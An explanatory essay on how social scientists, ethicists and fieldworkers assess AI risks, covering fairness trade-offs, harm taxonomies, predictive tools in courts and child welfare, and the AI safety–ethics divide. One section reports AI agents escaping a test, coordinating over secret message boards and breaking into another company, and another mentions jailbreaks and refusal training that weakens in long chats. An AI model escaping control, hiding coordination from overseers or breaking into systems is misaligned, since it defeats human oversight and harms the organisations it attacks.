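# How social scientists and ethicists contribute to the assessment of AI systems' risks

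## Who assesses the risks of AI, and what the social sciences add

Assessing the risks of an AI system means finding out whom it may harm, in what way, how badly and how often. Engineers do much of this work by testing the system before anyone relies on it. Lawyers, sociologists, anthropologists, psychologists, ethicists, teachers and the people on whom organisations use such systems do another part. Most of their work concerns the office, school or hospital that uses the system.

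An invented case shows why the engineers' tests can fall short. A city housing office gives emergency rent money to people about to lose their homes. It buys software that reads each application and flags likely fraud. In trials, the software caught 90 percent of fraudulent applications and wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest ones. The office then receives 10,000 applications, of which 200 are fraudulent. The software performs as it did in the trials, catching 180 of the 200, wrongly flagging 490 of the 9,800 honest applications, and sorting about 95 percent of the total correctly. Under the supplier's instructions, a caseworker should review every flagged file. But the office is short of caseworkers, and flagged files go to the bottom of the pile. The money runs out before anyone opens them, so the 490 honest applicants get nothing and some lose their homes.

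The 5 percent in this story is the *false positive rate*, the share of people without the sought trait whom a system flags. The *base rate*, the share of a population that has the trait, is 2 percent. Because honest applicants so far outnumber dishonest ones, flagging a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the dishonest ones. Here 490 of the 670 flags, or 73 percent, fall on honest people. A caseworker who knew this would treat a flag as a weak hint, but the office in effect treated it as a refusal.

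The supplier is the *developer*, which builds an AI system, and the office is the *deployer*, which uses it on or for people. The applicants are part of the *affected community*, which includes the people a deployer uses a system on and anyone else who bears its effects, whether or not they use it themselves. An evicted tenant's children are also part of it. A *harm* is what happens to a person, such as the eviction, and an *impact* is how an assessment records that harm, perhaps as "delayed payment, moderate".

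Wrongly denying someone a good such as a job, a benefit or care is an *allocative harm*. If the software mostly flags people whose foreign names officials have spelled in several ways, and the office writes to them as suspected cheats, there is also a *representational harm*, in which a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. Now suppose the developer trained and tested the software on files that the office had closed as fraud, but many of those were just botched paperwork. The software would then be good at finding botched paperwork, and its trial scores would be just as high. This would be a problem of *construct validity*, which is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure.

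Treating the software as *sociotechnical* means considering the model together with the people, organisation and rules around it. In this case, the pile on the caseworker's desk is part of the system.

### Who looks at what

Engineers would begin by measuring the model's error rates, trying to break it and comparing its results across groups. This is called *first-party evaluation* when the developer's own staff do it and *third-party evaluation* when an outsider does. Staff or outsiders may also carry out an *audit*, which checks a system's behaviour or outcomes against a stated standard, such as that honest applicants of every nationality should be equally likely to be flagged.

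Lawyers ask what duties the parties owed each other, for example whether the office had to give reasons for a refusal, or whether the supplier is liable if the buyer ignores the instructions. Many rules on AI rely on *compliance-based governance*, an attempt to control risk by requiring organisations to complete and document prescribed steps. One such step is the *impact assessment*, a structured written inquiry, usually done before a system is used, into whom it may affect and how.

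A sociologist or anthropologist observing the office would probably notice the pile within a week. A psychologist might give caseworkers identical files with and without a flag and see whether their decisions change. Ethicists ask whether stopping 180 cheats can justify refusing 490 honest people, which can't be settled by measuring error rates. They also supply many of the taxonomies of harm that assessors use. When a school deploys a tool, teachers see what pupils do with it after the trial ends. The tenants know things that nobody has recorded, such as what they gave up while they waited for a reply. A *participatory review* is an assessment in which affected people help to set the questions, judge the system or decide on it.

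The policy brief *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, from the research institute Data & Society, argues that technical assessment alone cannot govern AI, because a system's performance and failures depend partly on the setting in which it is used and on who operates it. The brief recommends that governments bring in people from the humanities and social sciences when they hire staff and buy systems.

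Engineers have a serious case for testing AI systems at the source, which an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University sets out, although it leans the other way. Supporters argue that safeguards added during training and release can reduce risks in all later uses, especially misuse, and that some outputs are harmful wherever they appear. Some scholars add that only the companies have the knowledge and money to do the work. Critics sometimes overlook a practical advantage, which is that a repair to the model reaches every deployer at once, while a season of fieldwork covers one office. The essay accepts that the developers' expertise is necessary but argues that it is not sufficient, partly because a firm is poorly placed to monitor itself and tends to fit new duties into its existing routines.

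### Where the approach came from

The idea that whole systems can cause disasters is older than modern AI. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that in some systems, parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and react too quickly for anyone to step in, so small faults will occasionally combine into a catastrophe, however careful the operators are.

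Science and technology studies, the field that examines how technical objects and social life shape each other, contributed a second idea, that designers cannot predict or control everything people will do with an object. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay traces this idea to Lucy Suchman's 1987 work and applies it to chatbots. Developers train a chatbot to refuse certain requests, but users then hold very long conversations with it, in which that training becomes less effective. Car makers already have to plan for "ordinary abuse", even when the contract forbids it.

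The same essay distinguishes a *hazard*, the possibility of a future harm, from the harm itself. After Hurricane Katrina, attention went to the broken levee, and a $14.5 billion flood-control system followed. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. According to the essay, AI regulation risks the same mistake, with each company reducing the hazard in its own component while nobody checks whether fewer people are harmed.

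Psychology entered AI safety differently, through work on *alignment*, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) starts from a plan to ask people many questions about which actions or answers are better, and to train a system on the replies. But people are biased and often don't know enough to answer. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers, a human judge picks a winner, and both systems train to win. Debate can give people true answers they could not have found alone if honesty is the winning strategy, but it trains the systems to exploit the judges' prejudices if the judges are weak.

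Which of these happens depends on facts about people, so Irving and Askell proposed to study it without any AI, by having two people debate in front of a third. Their informal trials had mixed results. In one game, only the debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge at the end. The honest player won most of the time. In a debate between experts on theoretical computer science, the lay judge believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed. Irving and Askell concluded that a background in machine learning was not enough to design such experiments well. In the accompanying announcement on OpenAI's website, they invited social scientists to apply for full-time jobs at OpenAI.

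The call was narrower than its title suggests. It asked mainly for people who could run careful experiments on human judgement to improve a training method. It dealt mostly with the values of one person at a time, on the grounds that even this was hard. Part of it is also out of date, because the human debaters stood in for machines that could not yet argue in ordinary language, and today's machines can. The questions about the judges remain, but even answering all of them would not have led anyone to study the housing office, where the older sociological tradition would have started.

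### Two research communities

That difference is found throughout the field, where researchers who study harm from AI have mostly worked in two communities, "AI safety" and "AI ethics". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces their separate origins. Safety research goes back to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and their concern with *existential risk*, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Bostrom argues that because the possible outcomes are so far apart, prevention has to begin before the danger appears. Safety researchers typically look for badly specified goals or systems that escape human control. Ethics research draws on critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies. Ethics researchers look for institutions that use AI to repeat old injustices on a larger scale, and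 ask whose values a system serves.

Ethics researchers complain that speculation about unlikely catastrophes draws talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting, most of them in marginalised groups. Safety researchers, and engineers more generally, reply that a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" gives the person training a model very little to act on. Roytburg and Miller call the first complaint the distraction argument and the second the scoping argument. Both have force in the housing case, since "be fair to tenants" is too vague to serve as a specification, and no specification of the model would have moved those files up the pile.

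Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the AI safety and ethics communities are, using 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. About 45 percent of the papers used only safety terms, 46 percent used only ethics terms, and 9.5 percent used both. They then mapped who had written papers together and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one community. The links between the communities were fragile, since 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of them.

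The division looks real, but the headline figure probably overstates it. By the same vocabulary count, 51 percent of authors with two or more papers had used terms from both sides. Computer science conferences are also a poor place to look for sociologists and lawyers, who tend to publish in journals and books.

Some authors have tried to join the two concerns. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from present systems can make other existential risks worse, so work on one problem partly addresses the other. Specialists' main worries also vary too much to divide them neatly into two blocs. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, no single risk was in the top three of more than 27 percent.

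### The dispute of September 2026

The distraction argument had been in the press for years. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature* ran an editorial in 2023 urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The argument became prominent again in September 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for a slowdown in AI development and spoke of a danger to humanity's existence.

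Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called tech executives' warnings of AI doom "a highly convenient way" to avoid harms already known. The argument holds even if the executives are sincere. Lennard points out that the warnings arrived just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru made the more specific charge that, by presenting faulty products as superintelligent, the companies were lobbying to police themselves and to escape liability under existing law.

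*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published the same day as Lennard's article, offers another possible explanation for the timing. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped control during a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. By late August it was known that about 1,200 agents had been involved, coordinating over secret message boards. Anthropic and Meta also reported break-ins by their own agents. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Futrelle concluded that the public should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively, a message that a company seeking to regulate itself would be unlikely to want. The break-ins do not establish Hubinger's figure, but they make it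 hard to call loss of control purely hypothetical.

Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, drew a different lesson from the same incident. The independent investigators had treated governance as outside their remit, yet they described several human decisions about the test's design that contributed to the break-in. OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May. Domino and Weedon object to locating the risk inside the model, because doing so shifts responsibility to the laboratories and their technical experts and neglects questions of rights and accountability. Theirs seems the most useful contribution to the dispute, because they treat the event that most alarmed safety researchers as a sociologist would treat the housing office, by asking who set it up, who noticed, and what they did next.

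Others wanted to address both existing and future harms. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), for example, the digital rights group Fight for the Future demanded regulation that would hold companies accountable for harm already done and prevent future harm.

Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms is partly a factual question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. Talk of existential risk would have to produce effects such as more hype and investment, and those effects would have to divert effort from present harms. Each step is open to doubt. For example, the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. But the paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from current harms, which is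 close to Gebru's charge.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about AI catastrophe draws the public's attention away from immediate harms. In three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe items made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. The second experiment suggested some distraction, as readers of the catastrophe items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed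 statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

A few alarming headlines therefore do not seem to make ordinary readers forget present harms. But Lennard and Gebru are worried about companies and governments, and a survey of readers cannot settle that concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Roytburg and Miller counted nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, which suggests that neither field had pushed the other out of the conferences by 2025, but their count does not show how funding was distributed.

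## What ethical and conceptual analysis finds

Ethicists work mainly by argument. This lets them weigh the housing office's wrongful refusals against the fraud it stopped, and find risks before a system has hurt anybody. They ask what the designers assumed, whether those assumptions will hold where people use the system, and who will be harmed if they don't.

Much of the best-known work of this kind is about American courts. Before a trial, a judge decides whether to release the defendant. In many places the judge sees a score from a statistical tool that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime.

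### Five traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) object to a basic habit of fair machine learning, the branch of computer science that tries to build fairness into models. They wrote partly as insiders, having worked in the field themselves. Programmers learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it. This habit, called *abstraction*, makes software reusable. But fairness, they argue, is a property of a court or an employer, so it can't be found inside the box. They describe five traps that follow from abstraction.

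The *framing trap* is leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome. A supplier might guarantee that racial disparities in treatment will stay below a certain figure if the court uses the recommended cut-offs between low, medium and high risk. The guarantee assumes that judges follow the scores. If they follow them only sometimes, the real cut-off shifts, and if they overrule them more often for one kind of defendant, the guarantee may be worthless. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) recounts research that found a similar problem in Kentucky. Risk scores helped white defendants more than black ones, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities did.

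A designer falls into the *portability trap* by moving a tool to a place where its assumptions fail. French engineers once sent light bulbs and generators to West Africa without considering how villagers would share a generator or pay for the power, and the equipment failed. Even a large training set does not prevent this. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe a pretrial tool whose developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the standard cut-offs caused too many people to be detained.

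The *formalism trap* is mistaking a formula for the whole of a social idea. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, and a formula based only on the outcome cannot distinguish the two cases. American regulators look more closely at an employer if one group's hiring rate is below 80 percent of another's, but this guideline only starts the inquiry. The employer may then show that its hiring test relates to the job, and the rejected candidate may show that a less discriminatory test would have worked as well. Some computer scientists have used the 80 percent guideline as their definition of discrimination.

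A new tool also changes the behaviour of the people around it, and designers who forget this fall into the *ripple effect trap*. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist a private company's influence on their work. In sentencing, a score for dangerousness may lead judges to give less weight to aims that are not scored, such as rehabilitation.

Finally, the *solutionism trap* is failing to ask whether the problem needs technology. A court that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release anyone charged with a non-violent crime by default, but a team that starts with the software will not consider that option.

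Selbst and colleagues suggest checking for the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. They admit that nobody can model every social circumstance, and they ask designers to include at least one human element, such as the judge's response, in what they model. This advice is sensible, but designers can't use it to work out which element matters most in a given court.

### A taxonomy of harms

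The traps help an assessor see where a design may go wrong, but they do not list the harms to people that can result. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) compiles such a list from 172 articles and frameworks, most of them from computing research, and sorts the harms into five types.

| Type of harm | What happens | An example from the literature |
|---|---|---|
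| Representational | A system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group | Searches for typically black first names brought up more adverts containing the word "arrest" |
| Allocative | Someone wrongly loses a good or an opportunity | Advertisers target housing adverts by race, so some people see fewer homes |
| Quality of service | A product works worse for some groups | Speech recognition got 35 percent of words wrong for black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers |
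| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's control, health or privacy | A woman found that someone else was connected to her car through its app, after a break-up with a controlling partner |
| Societal | Damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts give a false impression that most people agree |

Earlier lists of harms often began with how a system goes wrong. One has four headings: discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement. Shelby and colleagues consider such lists useful for examining how a particular technology fails, but weak at anticipating who or what the failure will hurt.

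They also miss harms that involve no failure. The car's app let a connected user control the air conditioning remotely, as its makers intended, so a tester looking for malfunctions would have passed it. Another woman in the literature kept receiving adverts for maternity clothes after a miscarriage and had no way to tell the app what had happened. An assessor who starts from the five types has a reason to ask about violent ex-partners and lost pregnancies. The types also overlap, as they did in the housing office, and Shelby and colleagues found more than one harm in about 80 percent of the articles.

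Three years later, members of the same team used the taxonomy to check what researchers measure. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 articles. Of these, 57.3 percent assessed the model, 42.6 percent its output, and 25.4 percent how users interact with the output (some measures fell into more than one group). Nearly half of the 791 measured fairness. The database searches stopped in August 2023, so the figures don't cover newer tests of chatbots, but they suggest that researchers had concentrated on the parts of a system that are easiest to study in a laboratory.

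### Two kinds of fairness that cannot both hold

Researchers have so many measures of fairness partly because of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of black and white defendants labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that meets Northpointe's standard cannot also have equal error rates for both groups.

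The proof needs two more quantities. *Precision*, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who have the trait. The *detection rate*, or TPR, is the share of people with the trait whom the system flags. If p is the base rate, the false positive rate is

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a tool has a precision and a detection rate of 80 percent for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people would reoffend and 500 would not. The tool flags 400 of those who would reoffend. Since they make up 80 percent of its flags, it must also flag 100 of the 500 who would not, so its false positive rate is 20 percent.

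In group B, only 200 people would reoffend. The tool catches 160 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 who would not, a false positive rate of 5 percent. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

Flagging more harmless people in group B would equalise the false positive rates. At a rate of 20 percent, the tool would wrongly flag 160 of them alongside the 160 people it flags correctly, so half the flags in group B would be wrong. Apart from a useless tool that flags nobody, the conflict disappears only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool's flags are never wrong, so choosing a better algorithm won't remove it. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) reports a similar result for tools that give everyone a score instead of a yes or no.

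In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rates were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Although the formula is exact, the rates entered into it may be inaccurate. Records capture arrests rather than crimes, as Wang and colleagues point out, and heavier policing of black people produces more arrests. Differences in policing may therefore explain part of the gap in base rates, in which case equal precision at predicting arrests does not mean equal precision at predicting crime.

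### Why the choice is a moral one

Mathematical proofs show that a risk label cannot always have both equal precision and equal false positive rates across groups, but they don't settle which to give up. Equal precision means that a judge can trust the label to the same degree whichever group the defendant belongs to. Equal false positive rates mean that innocent people in each group run the same risk of being wrongly labeled. Choosing between them means deciding which inequality matters more, and that depends on what the label does to people.

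Selbst and colleagues compare errors in hiring and in court. When a program screens job applications, a false positive gives an unsuitable candidate an interview, while a false negative ends a suitable candidate's chances, so false negatives matter more. In court, a false positive can keep someone in jail. Chouldechova makes the related point that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

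Philosophers have tried to narrow the choice of fairness measures. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against requiring equal false positive rates, using a deliberately harmless example of a tool that predicts who is tall. Men are taller on average, so the tool will wrongly label a larger share of non-tall men than of non-tall women as tall. Yet a given score is no more likely to be wrong for a man than for a woman, and it is hard to see how the tool is unfair to anyone.

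*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds a practical objection, that a group's false positive rate can fall even as the group becomes worse off. In the worked example, if the police arrested another 500 harmless people from group A and the tool correctly cleared them all, the court would still jail the same 100 harmless people. But they would now be 100 out of 1,000 instead of 100 out of 500, so the false positive rate would fall from 20 to 10 percent.

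These arguments are strong reasons not to treat equal false positive rates as a target. A large gap in the rates may still matter, since it may be the first sign that something else is wrong.

Some philosophers conclude that the only criterion that matters for fairness is *calibration*, where a given score implies the same probability whichever group a person is in. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects this too. It argues that nobody thinks an ordinary hiring process is unfairly biased merely because it lacks calibration, and that there is no clear reason to judge software differently. Specialists still disagree about whether calibration, the most widely favoured criterion, is even necessary for fairness.

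Narayanan doubts that scholars should be the ones to settle what counts as fair. In 2016, journalists found that white people were more than twice as likely as black people to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan argues that the public should decide, through democratic politics, how much a delivery firm should do about centuries of segregation, and that a clever definition of fairness will not last if the public rejects it.

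This is persuasive as a warning about who has the authority to choose, but majorities can also be unfair, which is partly why laws against discrimination exist. The people affected by an agency's system may also have their own view. In Amsterdam, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates opposed the city's fraud model, Smart Check.

### Uses that accuracy may not justify

The fairness criteria all compare one group with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints based on such comparisons from the complaint that a person has not received the treatment they are due, regardless of how others were treated. Some scholars would not call denying someone their due unfair, but it may still be unjust.

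Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Critics of "precrime", which is locking people up for what they might do, would say no, arguing that the state owes people respect as responsible agents who can choose not to offend. If they are right, a more accurate score would not make the use of COMPAS just. Narayanan does not take a side, but complains that the attention to racial gaps has pushed this debate into the background.

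Narayanan had earlier joined Wang, Kapoor and Solon Barocas in a broader critique of *predictive optimisation*, their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and making decisions about the person on that basis. They found 47 possible examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages. They chose eight with serious consequences, including a tool for spotting children at risk of maltreatment, one that rates job candidates, and COMPAS, and assessed each against seven objections. They concluded that such tools do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their sellers promise. They therefore consider these uses "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers must justify them and critics need not prove harm each time.

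Most of the seven objections are about why such tools are not accurate or fair in practice. For example, training data don't match the place of use, people learn to game the inputs, and much of social life is hard to predict. The objection that good predictions may not lead to good decisions is the only one that would clearly still apply if the tools were perfectly accurate.

An accurate prediction is not enough to justify a decision, though this does not by itself make the decision illegitimate. If two students will both drop out unless someone intervenes, one because of poor marks and the other because of a planned move to another city, a perfect tool flags both, but extra tutoring helps only the student with poor marks. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. When a court sets high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, the bail itself can make reoffending more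 likely.

The evidence for the wider claim is also uneven. Wang and colleagues assessed eight tools against seven objections, and more than half of the 56 judgements rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, all seven do. They blame this partly on companies' secrecy, with some reason, but secrecy is a better argument for requiring disclosure than for concluding that the tools fail. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they no longer call these tools presumptively illegitimate and say instead that they "fail on [their] own terms".

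They do not condemn every use, since a travel agency that wrongly predicts who wants a holiday does little damage. They ask for more justification when the decision-maker is a government, when people cannot go elsewhere, and when the decision imposes a burden such as jail. They also suggest alternatives, such as simple published rules or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. All four have since joined a large group of researchers to write *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which discusses how to design systems around the effects of a decision instead of the accuracy of a forecast.

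### The reply that people are worse

Any argument against using a tool has to compare it with the people who would otherwise make the decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that human discrimination is extremely hard to prove because people lie about their reasons and often don't know them. Anyone with access to an algorithm can rerun its decision with only the applicant's sex changed, which is impossible with a manager's decision. An investigator can also see which data the developers used and what objective they set for the system.

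An algorithm may correct for other people's prejudice. If teachers write weaker recommendations for pupils of one race, a system that knows each applicant's race can learn that those pupils do better at college than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. The gains could be large. In a simulation based on release decisions in New York, using an algorithm to choose whom to jail could in principle have cut the number of people jailed by 42 percent with no increase in crime. Most of the benefit would go to black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten of those in jail.

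This is a strong reply to anyone who compares software with an imaginary unbiased judge. But Kleinberg and colleagues say themselves that it depends on developers keeping the training data and other records and letting outsiders examine them. They warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become even harder to detect. These conditions do not seem to be met in hiring, at least. Narayanan knows of no seller of automated hiring tools that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts who will do the job well. The New York figure also describes what an algorithm could achieve if judges acted on it, but Kentucky's judges responded very unevenly.

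The precrime objection is to jailing people for things they have not done. Even a perfectly transparent system can be used to do this, and judges do it too when they detain people on a hunch. The objection therefore applies to preventive detention in general, and a court would not answer it by dropping the software while keeping the practice.

Evidence can inform even the ethical debate over preventive detention. Narayanan cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. People considered even short periods in jail so bad that, by the study's estimate, only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify detention, and no existing tool could identify people who posed that much risk. Someone who accepts preventive detention in principle might therefore still oppose nearly every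 actual use of it.

### General-purpose models

Nearly all of this work concerns tools that sort people, and Narayanan's essay explicitly excludes generative AI. The fairness formula requires a decision, an outcome and a base rate. An assistant that drafts reference letters and explains tax forms has no single set of these, so an assessor can apply the formula to only one use at a time.

The five traps carry over better. Programmers were tempted to make their systems portable, and companies now sell that portability by offering the same model to schools, banks and hospitals. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) had already applied the traps to other fields, including AI safety, and found that safety researchers considered ripple effects only "in a narrowly formal manner".

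More recently, Domino and Weedon have applied the same kind of analysis to the risk lists that AI companies publish. They argue that these lists serve the companies' own purposes, including setting priorities and meeting regulations, and that words like "mitigation" and "safeguard" steer readers towards technical remedies. Their example is Anthropic's release of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. The American government issued an export control order because it was worried that a possible *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, could let users get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic suspended access but disputed the danger, and the government later lifted the restrictions.

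Public discussion was mostly about what the models could do, and Anthropic responded with a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Domino and Weedon point out that the government had given no clear process or standard of evidence for its order. The scale provides neither, but officials would still need to know whether a jailbreak works, which is a technical question, whatever procedure they followed.

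### When argument misleads

An invented case can make a weak claim look strong. Wang and colleagues imagine a state, West Dakota, that abolishes the minimum driving age and gives a licence to anyone who passes a driving test and gets a low-risk rating from a model. Accidents fall at first. Then families move to richer districts to improve their children's scores, other teenagers bully those who fail, and those who pass drive so carelessly that the safety gains vanish. Wang and colleagues say the scheme is obviously a bad idea because such consequences are easy to imagine.

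But a scenario can be easy to imagine and still be unlikely. Each step is a factual claim about how people behave, and whether the scheme saves lives depends on how large each effect is. A supporter could just as easily imagine teenagers being careful and fewer people dying. Critics of fairness work sometimes make a similar leap when they say that small technical fixes delay deeper reform. Narayanan, who has some sympathy with them, notes that their claim is hard to test.

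Argument can also reveal a problem before it causes harm. American transplant officials once considered allocating kidneys by a score based on how many years of life a transplant was likely to add. Younger patients would have ranked higher, so people with failing kidneys would have had less reason to look after them, because a transplant would have been more likely if their kidneys failed sooner. This was one reason the proposal was dropped. Nobody knows whether patients would have behaved that way, and finding out would have meant risking some patients' kidneys.

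A different weakness of taxonomies is that they do not show how often each harm happens. The woman with the car is one person, and the speech recognition errors may affect millions, but each takes up one line in the list. Counting the articles on each harm would not help much, because researchers study what interests them and what they can get funded. Shelby and colleagues add that their sources mostly reflect European and Western views, that they left out much of what community campaigners have written, and that people using a list may not look for harms missing from it. Comparing predicted with recorded harms can correct some of this, but harms that nobody reports will be missing from the records too.

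## What fieldwork finds in agencies, workplaces and AI companies

*Ethnography* can reveal some harms that nobody reports. An ethnographer spends time where people work, observes what they do, takes notes and asks about whatever seems odd. Most ethnographers also interview people, usually from a list of topics instead of a fixed questionnaire, so that they can follow up on unexpected answers. The slow part is the analysis afterwards, when they label each passage in the notes and transcripts and sort the labels into groups until patterns appear.

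A test of the housing office's software would start with an application and end with a flag. Fieldworkers study whether staff then look at the flag, whether they have to justify ignoring it, which shortcuts they take on a busy day, and who ends up with the extra work.

This research came late to child protection. An American Civil Liberties Union survey, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 American states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare by 2021. Yet *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) found only one study in its collection that had asked child-welfare workers about their concerns and needs, even though agencies were pressing workers to use the tools.

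### The hotline in Allegheny County

Researchers have since closely studied one hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours call it when they think a child is in danger. State law requires the county to investigate alleged abuse. For most other reports, which mainly allege neglect, hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator to the home. The visit may lead to help for the family or to a court removing the child.

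The staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how they use it. A caseworker takes the call, gathers information, recommends whether to investigate and then runs the tool. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the decision.

The first version used county records to predict how likely it was that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years if it did. The tool turned these predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and showed staff the highest score for any child in the report. If a child scored 18 or more for foster care, the screen showed that an investigation was mandatory, but a supervisor could refuse one by documenting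 the reasons.

One prediction is whether someone will call in a report, and the other is whether the authorities will remove the child from the home, so neither is a prediction of abuse itself. Later versions predict only removal.

The tool appears to still be in use. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, July 2026) describes its workings in the present tense and calls the third version, which went into service in 2019, the most recent. Elsewhere, Oregon stopped using an algorithm and California dropped its plans for one, partly over fears about racial bias.

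### When the score was wrong

For the tool's first year and a half, a technical fault made it read some of its inputs as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. Researchers could later work out what the score should have been. Nobody could ethically have run this as an experiment, because it would have meant giving staff false information about children at risk.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to find out whether staff notice when the tool is wrong. They studied records of 11,802 reports rather than observing staff at work. Staff investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after the tool arrived, probably because the agency investigates as many as it can. But their choices matched the scores more closely after it arrived, so they were not ignoring it.

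Staff also did not follow the tool blindly. When the screen showed an investigation as mandatory, they went ahead in 66 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent when it showed this by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

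De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as an argument against full automation, and it is a good one. Still, 57 percent of mistaken "mandatory" labels led to an investigation, although some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

It helped that the staff could open the original records, where the information was correct, and had learned to judge cases before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior staff who had made such decisions before the tool existed. If the effect lasts, the protection that experienced staff provide will weaken as they retire, and a test of the model would not reveal this.

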